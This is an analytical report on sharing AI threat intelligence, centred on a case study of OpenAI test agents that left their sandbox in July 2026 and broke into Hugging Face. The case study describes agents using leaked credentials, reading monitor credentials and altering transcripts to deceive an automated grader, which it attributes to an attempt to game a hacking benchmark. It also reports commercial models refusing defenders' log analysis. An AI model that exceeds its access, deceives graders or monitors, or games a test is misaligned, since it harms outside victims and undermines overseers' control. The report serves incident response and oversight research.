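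Other providers could use the February disclosure to look for the same combination of a huge number of prompts on a few subjects, nearly identical wording, and accounts that behave alike. Anthropic also published a sample prompt about data analysis. The sample only approximates the real prompts, so an exact-match rule built on it would be useless, but the sample does show reviewers how harmless each request looks.

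The public evidence is weaker on who did it and how much it mattered. The three labs had not responded when TechInformed reported the accusations, and Anthropic hasn't published the request data behind its attribution. Fortune (2026) raised the question of where standard industry practice begins. Anthropic calls distillation a legitimate method that AI companies routinely use on their own models, but objects to fake accounts, false identities and copying without permission. It also competes with these labs, and its February post uses the case to argue for limits on exports of advanced chips to China. These points don't disprove its account of the traffic, but the claim that the labs' progress depends "in significant part" on copying needs evidence from outside Anthropic.

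Anthropic said in February that it was sharing technical indicators with other AI labs, cloud providers and the authorities. A small provider that did not receive them had only the description and the sample prompt.

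## Who shares AI threat intelligence, and under what rules

Whether a small provider receives another company's threat indicators depends mostly on which sharing groups it belongs to. The best established are information sharing and analysis centers (ISACs), whose members, usually organisations in one industry, exchange threat intelligence. Most groups designed specifically for AI incidents are still only planned.

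The table lists the main voluntary US channels as of early December 2026. "The 2015 Act" is the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act, which protects companies that share certain security data.

| Channel | Members | What they share | How fast | Legal protection | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Sector ISACs** | Companies in one industry, such as banks or hospitals | Indicators, methods, warnings | No common deadline; automated feeds can take minutes | The 2015 Act, plus each center's rules | Operating |
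| **CISA's AI playbook** | CISA and its partners in government and industry | AI incidents and vulnerabilities | No binding deadline | The 2015 Act, where it applies | Published January 2025 |
| **Gold Eagle** | US agencies, AI developers, infrastructure operators | Software flaws that AI has found | After agencies validate the flaw | Possibly the 2015 Act, plus contract terms | Starting up |
| **Frontier Model Forum agreement** | Large AI developers | Vulnerabilities, threats, dangerous capabilities | No public deadline | The agreement itself, plus the 2015 Act where it applies | Announced March 2025 |
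| **SAFE** | Any AI developer, user, cloud company or researcher that joins | Agent incidents and some near misses | First report within four business days | None of its own | Draft |
| **Government AI-ISAC** | US agencies and companies | Threats, vulnerabilities and incidents involving AI | Undecided | Undecided | Planned, with no launch date as of February 2026 |

### Channels a company can use now

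For most companies, the sector ISAC is the best place to start sharing, because its members already have some reason to trust each other. That trust took time to build. At a conference panel covered by Cybersecurity Dive (2026), Denise Anderson of Health-ISAC recalled that in the early days of the financial services ISAC, banks didn't want their names on what they shared, which discouraged others from sharing. The ISAC made sharing easier, and once members could see who was contributing, they contributed more.

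Members sometimes share staff as well as data. In 2012, Iran-linked hackers attacking US banks knocked a small Midwestern bank offline because it had the same name as a large one. Other members of the financial center sent staff to help it restart.

CISA runs the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC), a partnership with companies and other governments. Its AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook explains how partners can share information about AI incidents and what CISA may do with that information. According to CISA, about 150 specialists shaped the playbook through two exercises, hosted by Microsoft and Scale AI. The playbook is guidance for using an existing partnership, so it doesn't create a new group or require anyone to report incidents.

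Companies may also get less information back from CISA than they used to. In Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026), Michael Daniel says the agency has sent fewer alerts over the past year because of cuts to its staff and funding. Daniel leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group through which companies share threat intelligence.

Gold Eagle is a newer federal clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities discovered by AI. According to Mondaq's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing*, agencies use it to validate reports, remove duplicates and get patches to the right people, but active incidents still go through other channels. If an agent breaks into a server through an unknown flaw, a report of the flaw would go to Gold Eagle, while an account of what the agent did next would go through those other channels.

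In March 2025 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for large AI developers, announced that its members had agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and capabilities of concern. The members then were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. This group is well placed to spot an attacker who moves from one major model to another, but small providers don't belong to it, and outsiders can't easily tell how much the members share.

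Some of these companies also cooperate directly. *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety* (Kitson, 2026) reports that the three companies had been working together for several weeks by mid-September. OpenAI and Anthropic were negotiating a binding agreement to test each other's commercial models, according to Mint's *OpenAI, Anthropic negotiate landmark deal to stress-test each other's AI models*. Such tests could find a weakness before an attacker does, but companies would still need a way to warn each other during an attack.

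In the European Union, the NIS2 Directive requires member states to let organisations exchange security information voluntarily, and national incident response teams work together through a common network. An organisation that voluntarily reports an incident under the directive takes on no extra obligations. However, the directive provides no general immunity like that in the 2015 Act, and data protection law still applies to the email and internet addresses in a report. In Britain, the National Cyber Security Centre's CISP platform has served as a confidential channel between companies and government. These are general cybersecurity channels, so they are better suited to reporting a stolen API key than an AI agent that exceeded its task.

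### What SAFE would add

The Shared AI Findings Exchange, or SAFE, is the most detailed proposal for agent incidents. The Open Secure AI Alliance, launched in July 2026 after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, published the draft on August 4. SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026) lists Nvidia, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face and Red Hat as the lead drafters.

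Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026) describes a proposal that would require members to report cases where an AI system accesses someone else's system without authorisation, breaches confidential information, or keeps probing a live target after its operator suspects it shouldn't. Members would also report certain near misses and preserve the prompts, agent traces, tool calls, permissions and credentials involved.

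Under the draft, "intent does not determine whether an event is reportable". An operator that thought its agent was in a simulation would still have to report a real break-in. This rule is sensible because the victim's loss is the same either way, and because confusion about what is real is one of the failures other operators most need to know about.

A member would notify affected organisations as soon as possible and send SAFE a confidential report within four business days. It would publish a preliminary account within 30 days where appropriate, and report on repairs within 90 days. Cybersecurity Dive also reports a 72-hour limit for telling customers about a credible exposure of their data.

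These deadlines are much shorter than some recent reporting delays. An OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to an Australian government health statistics portal in June 2026. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI backs Singapore's call for AI incident transparency*, OpenAI identified the breach in August and told the government on September 10 by emailing a public mailbox. OpenAI would have missed the four-day deadline if it ran from the date the company identified the breach. But the access had already gone unnoticed for weeks by then, and reporting deadlines don't make companies detect breaches sooner.

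SAFE would analyse the reports for recurring failures. The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) suggests that the group could then publish reusable tests, detection rules and reference configurations. These would suit agent failures, many of which, as described earlier, have no signature to match and no patch to install.

The draft's biggest weakness is that the alliance lacks several major AI developers. Tech.eu's *Nvidia defends open source AI alliance* (2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta still had not joined in October. Agents from the first three have all broken into outside systems. A member whose agent runs on one of these companies' models could report its own logs, but it couldn't supply the developer's records or check whether other customers had the same problem.

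When asked whether rivals would share, Nvidia's Mark Weatherford conceded that market pressures would make some companies hesitate, but pointed to the hundreds waiting to join. The long queue shows that companies like the idea, but it is weak evidence that they will submit embarrassing reports, because joining is easy and SAFE isn't collecting reports yet. In September, the Open Secure AI Alliance's home page, *AI security has to be built in the open*, still listed SAFE as a request for comments.

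### The dispute over a separate center

The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center (AI-ISAC), led by the Department of Homeland Security. In February 2026, Nick Andersen, then CISA's head of cybersecurity, said the plan for the center was still a "pre-decisional memo", according to Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says*. He gave no launch date and said the government didn't want to duplicate what private groups already did. A private body also uses the name AI-ISAC, so a company contacted by "the AI-ISAC" has reason to ask who runs it and who will see the reports it submits.

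*Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information*, from the information technology industry's own threat-sharing center (IT-ISAC), argues that the government shouldn't build a separate center for AI threats. AI is one of many tools attackers use, and nobody has set up a separate center for phishing or custom malware. Existing centers look at all the threats to their members together and know how each sector works. They already have forums on AI and trusted ways to exchange sensitive information with the government, and nothing prevents officials from sharing any intelligence they have on AI threats today.

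I think IT-ISAC's argument against a second information-sharing center is right for attackers who use AI, though IT-ISAC has an obvious interest in avoiding a competitor. A bank that receives a fraudulent email needs much the same warning whether a person or a model wrote it, and a second center would split the evidence.

The argument is much weaker for failures of AI systems themselves. An ISAC groups companies by industry, but when an agent starts evading its permissions, the warning needs to reach organisations running the same model or agent software, which might include a hospital, a bank and a games studio. The evidence is also different. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* describes a workshop of more than 400 people, who found that ordinary network and identity monitoring may miss prompt injection or changes in a model's behaviour, and that isolating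 one machine may not contain an agent with access to several services.

A flaw in one model also tends to appear in others. *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026) surveyed 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and found that they used incompatible categories and had different rules about what recipients may pass on. A researcher with an attack that works on a dozen companies' models could spend a day or more filling in forms. The paper's system, FLARE-AI, turns one submission with as few as six required answers into a report for each affected developer and database. In July 2026 it was a demonstration that delivered reports to only a few organisations.

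There have been several calls for more central coordination. Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025) recommends an organisation to coordinate and triage flaw reports, and Hersman's *Before the Next Mythos Moment* (2026) argues for an AI threat fusion center. According to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, NIST plans to create a community for people who manage AI incidents and study what they need to share.

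AI may not need a new ISAC. An existing center could run an exchange for agent failures if it accepted trajectories and tests as well as indicators, and admitted companies from any industry. It matters more that the developers of the most widely used models take part, because a new center without them would have less information than the Frontier Model Forum.

### What the 2015 Act protects

The 2015 Act gives companies liability protection when they share "cyber threat indicators" and defensive measures with each other or with the federal government. It also protects cybersecurity collaboration from antitrust claims and limits how regulators can use what companies submit. According to CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*, the Act also protects defensive monitoring that might otherwise break wiretapping rules.

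The protection applies only to sharing the information, so a company whose agent damaged someone's server could still be sued for the damage. Before sharing, the company must also remove personal information that it knows is unrelated to the threat.

AI makes it harder to decide what counts as a threat. Provider A's fake accounts used stolen or fraudulent credentials in some cases, but otherwise they sent ordinary prompts, as any customer would. The Act's definition excludes conduct that only violates consumer terms of service, and a lawyer might argue that this exclusion covers some model copying. An agent that breaks into another company's computers fits the definition much better than one that deletes its own user's files with valid permissions. Daniel thinks the existing definitions could cover much of what AI companies need, but wants Congress to add terms for things like distillation.

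On December 5, 2026, the Act was in force but due to expire on December 11. Its original term ended in September 2025, and Congress has since extended it through short-term funding bills. It has lapsed twice (Bureaucracy Times, *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice*, 2026). *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes the latest extension.

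A long renewal has support from both parties, but Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible, has blocked it. He wants an amendment to stop officials from pressing social media companies to restrict speech. MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* reports that the House included an extension to 2035 and a definition of AI in its version of the annual defence bill. The Senate had not passed its own version. The Ritz Herald's *Congress Clears Major Energy Permitting Overhaul as Shutdown Talks Continue* (2026) reports that negotiators were discussing another stopgap, until late March, in early December. That stopgap could carry another short extension.

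Daniel hasn't seen much change in the amount of sharing, but suspects that the uncertainty has discouraged new organisations from starting. That seems likely, because a company that has yet to hire staff and lawyers has good reason to wait, while one with a system already running can pause it if the law lapses. Any company that relies on the Act should decide now what it would stop sharing on December 12.

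US law normally requires groups that advise federal agencies to hold open meetings, which could expose unfixed vulnerabilities that companies and officials need to discuss. The Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council was exempt, but the Department of Homeland Security ended it in March 2025 and planned ANCHOR-CI as its replacement. An exemption keeps a discussion private but doesn't give participants immunity from lawsuits. Companies should confirm that a meeting is exempt before they describe an unfixed vulnerability there.

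### Why companies hold back

Even if the 2015 Act were made permanent, companies would still have good reasons to share little. An honest incident report can become evidence in a lawsuit over the incident. It can also reveal information useful to competitors, since an agent's trajectory may include the system prompt, the design of its tools and the point at which the monitor detected the problem. Attackers could also use that last detail. Customers' code and documents may appear in almost any step, and a four-day deadline leaves little time to remove them.

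Antitrust is a more confusing obstacle because companies are discussing two different kinds of cooperation. InfoCom's *OpenAI, Anthropic και DeepMind συνεργάζονται για την ασφάλεια της AI* (2026) reports that lawyers warned coordination among the big labs could count as restricting output. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggested a government exemption for safety work, while OpenAI's Chris Lehane thought none was needed. Aidan Gomez, who runs the rival developer Cohere, objected that the leading labs could use calls for stricter safety to set rules that protect their lead.

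Antitrust concerns are strongest when companies agree to slow development or set common conditions for releasing models. Sending a rival the address of a malicious server carries much less legal risk. US antitrust agencies said in 2014 that properly designed exchanges of cyber threat information were unlikely to cause problems. Sharing evidence of distillation falls somewhere in between, because the suspected attacker may be a competitor. If five labs share evidence and each decides for itself whether to ban an account, that looks like defence, but an agreement to refuse a competitor's business could look like a boycott.

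Reputational risk may be the strongest deterrent to sharing. A company that reports 10 near misses looks more dangerous than one that had 50 and reported none. CNA notes that AI companies have often disclosed agent breakouts weeks or months afterwards, in some cases only after independent researchers had found them.

### A free-rider problem

Companies can also benefit from other people's reports without writing any. Suppose ten AI companies each discover one attack a year. Investigating it properly, removing private data and getting a lawyer's approval costs the company $30,000, and the report saves each of the other nine $10,000. The group gains $90,000 from every report, three times what it costs. One company's yearly result depends on what it and the others do:

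| | The other nine share | Nobody else shares |
|---|---|---|
| **It shares** | Gains $60,000 | Loses $30,000 |
| **It keeps quiet** | Gains $90,000 | $0 |

Each of the ten companies is $30,000 better off not sharing its threat intelligence, whatever the others do. But if none of them shares, each gains nothing instead of the $60,000 it would gain if they all did.

The group could send reports only to companies that contribute. A company that kept quiet would then earn $0 instead of $90,000, so sharing would pay as long as the others shared too. But a small company with no security team may have nothing to contribute, and others may send in worthless indicators to keep their access.

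Such a rule also works badly when one member sees far more attacks than the rest. In an invented example, a large lab that discovers ten attacks a year would spend $300,000 on reports and gain at most $90,000, so it would do better to leave. This imbalance may be part of the reason the largest AI developers prefer a small group of similar companies to an exchange open to hundreds.

Making reports cheaper is more promising. If a standard form and clear legal protection cut the cost of a report to $8,000, and other members' sightings of the same attacker are worth $10,000 to the sender, the sender gains by sharing even if nobody else does. Reputation within the group can also help, as the banks' experience suggests. But naming the sender works best for reports about outside attackers, because a company is less likely to want to be known for its own agent's mistakes.

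### What aviation does differently

SAFE is modeled on NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System. A pilot who nearly lands on the wrong runway can report it confidentially to NASA, even if nobody was hurt and nobody else noticed. NASA's analysts remove identifying details and warn the industry about recurring hazards.

NASA doesn't license pilots or punish them. The Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates them, generally can't use a report against the person who sent it unless the report concerns an accident or a crime. If a pilot breaks a rule unintentionally and files a report within ten days, the regulator will also usually waive the penalty, even if it learns of the violation from another source. Pilots therefore benefit from filing, which changes the calculation in the table above.

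SAFE would copy the confidentiality and the neutral analysts but not the waiver. Axios reports that it has no formal safe harbor, which would protect companies from the legal consequences of what they disclose. A private alliance can't create one because only legislators and regulators can waive penalties. The drafters are relying on the security industry's habit of sharing, but that habit developed from reporting other people's attacks, which is different from admitting that your own agent broke into a customer's network.

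Anonymity would also protect AI companies less than it protects pilots. Individual pilots file tens of thousands of aviation reports a year, so a report without names is hard to trace. Only a few companies run the largest agent tests, and anyone in the industry could guess which one had an incident involving thousands of agents and an unreleased model. SAFE calls for a public account within 30 days, which would make guessing even easier.

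Nvidia's Justin Boitano compares the harness, the software that connects a model to its tools, to an aircraft's flight recorder. Flight recorders mainly serve accident investigators, who can demand evidence, whereas NASA's system relies on voluntary reports. The comparison is still useful if the agent can't alter the record.

Voluntary reports are better for discovering kinds of failure than for measuring how often failures happen. If SAFE received twice as many reports next year, agents might be misbehaving more, or companies might have become more willing to report it.

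The US government has begun to discuss the missing legal protection. On November 12, 2026, President Trump's AI task force considered ways for infrastructure companies to report vulnerabilities and attacks without fear of legal consequences, and national standards for AI developers' incident reports. Until these discussions produce rules, a company gains little from reporting an embarrassing near miss beyond the goodwill of its peers.

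## One incident traced alert by alert: OpenAI and Hugging Face, July 2026

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their isolated environment and into Hugging Face's production systems. By then OpenAI had received several correct warnings, the first more than six weeks earlier. Both companies later published detailed accounts, so outsiders can follow OpenAI's alerts and Hugging Face's side by side.

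### What the agents did

OpenAI based the test on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which a model has to attack a program through one specified weakness. According to OpenAI, 198 of the tasks had not been solved by any of its models, and some of those may be impossible. Agents that got stuck looked for other ways to pass. Of the tasks they discussed with one another, 93% came from the unsolved 198.

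The agents had no direct internet access, but they could reach the server that supplied their software packages. They left notes for each other on it and exploited flaws in it to make it fetch outside pages for them. Agents had been doing both since May, during training runs. In July, agents in the ExploitGym tests found leaked credentials belonging to Hugging Face users, uploaded a malicious dataset, and moved further into the company's systems from there. In under 13 hours they went from running code in one place to having administrator-level control across several clusters (groups of machines managed together). They ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's data-processing workers and downloaded four private code repositories.

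The damage to customers was small. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, which summarizes Hugging Face's own reconstruction, the only customer content the agents reached was solutions to two hacking benchmarks, stored in five datasets.

Hugging Face concluded that the agents wanted to steal the answers, according to a passage quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026). The transcripts suggest a slightly different motive. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, investigated with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that the agents had worked out how to generate correct answers within hours. But they believed that an automated grader would read their transcripts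 and reject any answer they had reached by cheating, and they hoped Hugging Face held clues about how the grader worked. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the break-in couldn't have raised their scores.

### OpenAI's alerts

All times are UTC.

| Date | Signal | Who saw it | What they decided | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Late May** | An agent using the improvised message board, and forbidden internet access | An internal team | OpenAI doesn't say | Agents kept sharing methods and gained administrator rights over the package server on June 26 |
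| **June 27** | A port sweep inside the research network | On-call responders | Traced it to the ExploitGym test and advised that the run needn't stop | The run continued until heavy agent activity knocked the server offline on July 4 |
| **July 5** | An alert about the outage | Incident responders | Took the server offline, revoked credentials, closed the known flaw and rebuilt it | Tests resumed on July 7, and agents were back on the internet at 00:06 on July 8 |
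| **July 16** | Hugging Face's public disclosure | OpenAI, as a customer | Asked Hugging Face whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data | Nobody connected it with the tests |
| **July 19, 12:03** | Unusual identity-related calls by accounts tied to the package server | Security staff | Investigated and traced them to ExploitGym | Responders began stopping the runs at 17:37 |

None of OpenAI's own signals was a false alarm. The problems were in what people concluded from the signals and who else was told about them.

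The June responders had worked out that agents were using the package server as a message board and as a route into other parts of the network. OpenAI doesn't explain why they let the run continue. One plausible reason is that agents are supposed to attack software in ExploitGym, so the responders may have taken an alert about hacking for normal test activity. If so, they correctly identified the source of the activity but didn't ask whether the test permitted it.

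A week later, the leaders of the July 5 response didn't know about the message board or understand what it meant, although an internal team had seen it in May and on-call staff had described it in June. They treated the event as a server compromise and rebuilt the server, which wiped the agents' notes as a side effect. Within three days of the rebuilt server coming online, the agents had found another flaw and were leaving messages in folder names.

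The July 5 alert reflects somewhat poorly on the detectors because it came from an outage, which any operations team would have noticed. If the agents had disrupted the server less, they might have kept administrator control of it for longer. OpenAI's timeline lists no further OpenAI alert until July 19, and the whole intrusion at Hugging Face took place in between.

On July 19 the delay was shorter, at five hours and 34 minutes from the alert to the first stops, but the agents still extended their access during it. Two hours and 40 minutes after the alert, agents used stolen credentials to read 956 secrets from OpenAI's cloud storage, including credentials for the sensors of the monitoring tool that had raised the alert. OpenAI's timeline doesn't mention any use of the sensor credentials, but an intruder holding them might have been able to interfere with the monitoring. By 16:00 the agents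 controlled a host machine, and at 16:48 they created a new administrator account. Three minutes before the stops began, one agent solved its assigned task in the intended way.

June 27, July 5 and July 19 all fell on a weekend. The last alert arrived at about five on a Sunday morning in San Francisco, where OpenAI is based. Agents keep running at weekends, when many senior people are off work, but three dates prove very little, and OpenAI doesn't blame staffing.

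### Hugging Face's detection

The intrusion at Hugging Face began on Saturday, July 11. From the first disclosure of secrets to the last recorded action, after staff had cut the agents' network access, it lasted about 58 hours. noze gives the number of agent actions that investigators recovered for each day of the wider campaign:

| July 9 | July 10 | July 11 | July 12 | July 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
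| 3,779 | 1,135 | 7,677 | 3,892 | 1,130 |

Two thirds of the activity fell on the Saturday and Sunday.

Hugging Face had no signature for the attack and detected it when language-model triage connected several signals. A post for SANS, a security training organisation, describes the early reconnaissance as a series of low-confidence probes, each too weak to escalate. Its writer, Rob T. Lee, co-wrote a post-mortem that Hugging Face's team reviewed.

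A rough calculation shows why combining weak signals works. Suppose that one machine in 100,000 is compromised, and that each of several different warnings appears on 2% of healthy machines and 30% of compromised ones. Each warning multiplies the odds of a compromise by 15. One warning raises the probability to only 0.015%, which nobody would investigate. Three on the same machine raise it to about 3%, and five raise it to 88%.

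These invented figures assume that the warnings are independent. In practice, one software update can set off several at once, and adding them up would then produce a high-confidence false alarm. A language model may help by reading the warnings and identifying a single harmless change that explains them all.

Hatagale, in *Inside the HuggingFace AI Agent Intrusion (Part 2)*, reports that Hugging Face's system correlated the signals but failed to raise the alert's severity and page the on-call team. noze agrees about the severity but says the signals were never correlated. Hatagale's version fits better with Hugging Face's own statement that correlated signals flagged the compromise. Neither account gives the hour of the first alert, so it's hard to know how long the mistake delayed the response. The attack took 13 hours to reach administrator-level control, so even a delay of half a night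 would have mattered.

The company's new rule is that serious signals page someone within minutes on any day, but this prevents a repeat only if the software assigns the right severity.

### Models that refused to help the defenders

Hatagale and noze both say the commercial models that refused much of Hugging Face's log analysis were Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable. The refusals are understandable, because an attacker could also claim to be investigating a break-in.

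The company instead ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, on its own machines, so the stolen credentials didn't pass through another company's servers. The agents had compressed and scrambled much of the data they moved, and a simple text search of the logs found only a quarter of the stolen secrets. GLM-5.2 found the key in the logs, where the agents had leaked it, and decoded the rest. If the staff had stopped at the text search, they could have left three quarters of those secrets unrevoked.

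OpenAI's cyber classifiers also interfered with the analysis by Wijk and colleagues, who were investigating on OpenAI's premises at its invitation. OpenAI gave them a version without the classifiers, but most victims of an attack on a Sunday night would not have that option.

OpenAI (2026) added Hugging Face to its trusted-access programme after the incident. Programmes like this help defenders who enrol in advance, but verifying a stranger's identity takes time that a company under attack doesn't have. In the SANS post, Lee advises testing a capable open-weight model before an incident, and Hugging Face recommends the same. This seems right for any organisation that can afford the hardware, although attackers can download the same models.

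The logs also mixed real attacks with the agents' monologues and with benchmark code that looked like rootkits (programs that hide an intruder's presence). Staff couldn't tell the attacks from the rest, so they rebuilt roughly a third of the company's infrastructure from clean copies. Rebuilding is expensive, but checking every suspicious file could have taken longer and still missed a malicious one.

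### How the two inquiries met

OpenAI wrote to Hugging Face on July 17, the day after the public disclosure, seeking reassurance about its own data. Neither company knew at the time that OpenAI was the attacker's operator. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) dates this contact to July 16, based on a talk OpenAI gave at the Black Hat security conference.

The companies found the link through a routine request. After the July 19 alert, OpenAI's responders found that the agents had been storing files in an account at an outside company, which OpenAI calls Organization 1. The account belonged to an ordinary user whose credentials had leaked. The files included credentials for Hugging Face, so on July 20 OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke them. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them while responding to an intrusion into its own systems.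 It had also found the hostname of OpenAI's package server and the same outside account.

Some of these matches are stronger evidence than others. Two unrelated attackers can pick up the same leaked credential, and both might use the same exposed account for storage. The name of an internal OpenAI server is much harder to explain by coincidence. Together, the matches left little doubt, and OpenAI announced its involvement on July 21.

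In that announcement, OpenAI wrote that its security team had discovered the anomalous activity internally, which is true of the activity on OpenAI's own network. But Hugging Face discovered and stopped the attack on its own systems, and OpenAI needed Hugging Face's evidence to recognise OpenAI's part in the attack. Engadget's *OpenAI's rogue agent went on a hacking spree that lasted days*, citing Reuters, reports that OpenAI took a week to discover the breach, by which time Hugging Face had contacted the FBI. The delay is longer if counted from earlier events. By OpenAI's own dates, nine days passed between the first theft of Hugging Face's secrets and the match, and more than 11 between the agents' return to the internet and the alert of July 19.

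### What an earlier exchange could have changed

An exchange of indicators on July 17 would have come too late for Hugging Face, whose staff had shut the agents out four days earlier, but it could still have helped OpenAI. If Hugging Face had answered OpenAI's question with a list of suspicious hostnames and accounts, OpenAI could have found its own server on the list. It would then probably have had enough time to stop the tests before agents took over a research cluster on July 19.

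Hugging Face had ordinary reasons not to send such a list. It didn't know who the attacker was, and sending its evidence to every customer who asked could have warned the attacker. Its public post described the method but gave no hostnames. It would have been better to share the hostnames within a small trusted group, provided that OpenAI belonged to it and someone there ran the search.

The warning would have had to come earlier to protect Hugging Face. There was reason to give one after May 26, when agents in one of OpenAI's training runs found six leaked Hugging Face user tokens and used them to create a repository and set up a relay on the site. It's unclear whether the team that noticed forbidden internet access that month knew about this. OpenAI has found no connection between these events and the July intrusion, so revoking the six tokens wouldn't by itself have prevented it. But a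 warning might have led Hugging Face to look for other leaked credentials. The 14 user credentials that agents found on July 10 were in a public dataset on Hugging Face's site, where the company could have searched for them.

This is the kind of near miss that the SAFE draft would ask companies to report.

Of the missing exchanges of information, the one inside OpenAI would have been the easiest to set up. If the people who saw the message board in May had contacted those who investigated the port sweep in June, and both groups had contacted the leaders of the July 5 response, someone would have had three reports of agents deliberately working around their limits, which look very different from a server fault. This required only a shared record of odd model behaviour that security staff would check during an incident, with no change to any law or sharing group.

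### What METR and Redwood Research found

Wijk and colleagues had about 1,300 transcripts and a copy of the main message board. They counted roughly 1,200 agents and more than 70,000 messages and files on the board between July 8 and 13. About 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. An unreleased research model powered about 95% of the agents involved, and GPT-5.6 Sol powered the rest.

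The agents were surprisingly organised. One handed out hundreds of assignments, and others recruited agents with little budget left to run experiments likely to ruin those agents' chances of passing. Many recognised that the attack was outside their task. One wrote "This is arguably unauthorized" in its reasoning but carried on to get the solution. A few declined to take part.

The most worrying finding for anyone designing a monitor is that the agents looked for ways to falsify their transcripts because they expected a grader to read them. They developed a technique that made a transcript show one command while the agent ran another. At least 96 transcripts, about 7%, contained output altered in this way. All the cases the investigators found were small tests and easy to spot, but they couldn't rule out subtler ones that they had missed.

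OpenAI's report appears to conflict with this, because it says that none of the attempts OpenAI observed affected the logs its graders and monitors ultimately receive. Both statements can be true only if those monitors use a different record from the transcripts OpenAI gave the investigators. OpenAI should clarify this, because a monitor that checks only actions is of limited use if an agent can add false actions to the record.

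The agents showed no similar interest in editing their reasoning. They seem to have assumed that no grader would read it, and they openly described their plans to deceive the grader. A monitor reading the chain of thought would therefore have had plenty of evidence, including from the agents that refused to join. A refusal would reveal the attack if the agent explained that others were breaking into a company's servers.

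Critics have questioned how independent the investigation was, and their objections have some force. OpenAI chose the dates and agreed the seven questions in advance. It could remove any non-public information from the report and limited direct quotes from the agents' reasoning to 30 snippets. The investigators had six days on the premises. They couldn't run the research model because OpenAI had restricted access to it, and they had to request their data. They took no payment but used about $400,000 in free API credits. They also acknowledge that they didn't want to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future.

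Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so the investigators had to rely heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, to review them. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious code change under an innocent description, and the model reviewing that transcript didn't make the deception clear. Another reviewing model missed a large amount of data. The investigators saw no sign that it was lying to them but aren't confident that they would have noticed.

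The investigators' account of what the agents did on the board from July 8 to 13 still deserves a fair amount of trust. OpenAI invited them back twice after they pointed out gaps in the data. They also traced a random sample of 100 messages to their senders and concluded that the agents in their dataset accounted for well over 95% of the relevant traffic. Their account is not evidence for OpenAI's statements about its monitoring or response, because both were outside the agreed scope, as was the compromise of OpenAI's own cluster on July 19.

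### OpenAI's new rules

Before the incident, OpenAI was already using language models to monitor the reasoning of its internal coding agents and of many training runs. Those monitors didn't run on the ExploitGym tests, as OpenAI acknowledged in August, and the production safeguards were off too. More accurate monitors would not have closed this gap in coverage.

OpenAI now requires this monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in training or testing, and for all tool use by its Astra-class models. It has also changed how it responds to flags. Besides the 30-minute limits for notifying staff and for pausing activity they can't show to be a false alarm, the most severe alerts, such as those for an agent crossing a critical security boundary, now page staff at any hour. OpenAI is building software to end a test automatically if nobody answers the page.

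If the time limit for pausing tests had applied on July 19, staff paged at 12:03 would have had to pause them by 12:33, more than two hours before agents read the stored secrets.

It's less clear what would have happened on June 27. The port sweep was real, so the alert wasn't a false positive, and the rule, read strictly, required a pause. But responders who believed that a hacking test explained the hacking could easily have cleared the alert. The rule needs to be explicit that finding the cause isn't enough to clear an alert, and staff need a written list of what each test allows. OpenAI is writing a framework that lists unauthorised coordination between agents as a possible trigger for escalation. Under that framework, a message board would count as an incident in itself.

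### Would the current monitor have caught it?

OpenAI says its current monitoring system, had it been running, would have caught the first relevant activity and paged the security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face.

This is probably roughly right, because the agents wrote down what they were doing and there were many of them. More than 50 agents had found the main board within a few hours of the first message. A monitor with only a 10% chance of catching each agent would have had a 99.5% chance of catching at least one of 50, if its misses were independent. They wouldn't be fully independent, because agents that write in the same style can escape the same monitor. Still, an attack is much easier to detect when hundreds of agents write down what they are doing than when a single agent writes little.

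The claim is still weaker than it sounds, because OpenAI made it in hindsight, after using what it learned from the investigation to improve its monitor's recall on the kinds of behaviour that occurred. OpenAI doesn't say how much of that improvement went into the system it now runs. If most of it did, the monitor was tested on behaviour it had already been improved to detect. The result would then be weak evidence of what the monitor would have caught if OpenAI had simply switched it on in early July, and weaker evidence of what it would catch in a different kind of incident.

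OpenAI also gives no false positive rate. The ExploitGym runs involved tens of thousands of agents, all told to hack something. If there were 30,000 and the monitor wrongly raised a severe alert on 1% of the innocent ones, staff would have received nearly 300 false alerts along with the true ones. Software can group these, but a team that gets hundreds of alerts from a hacking test may well mute them all.

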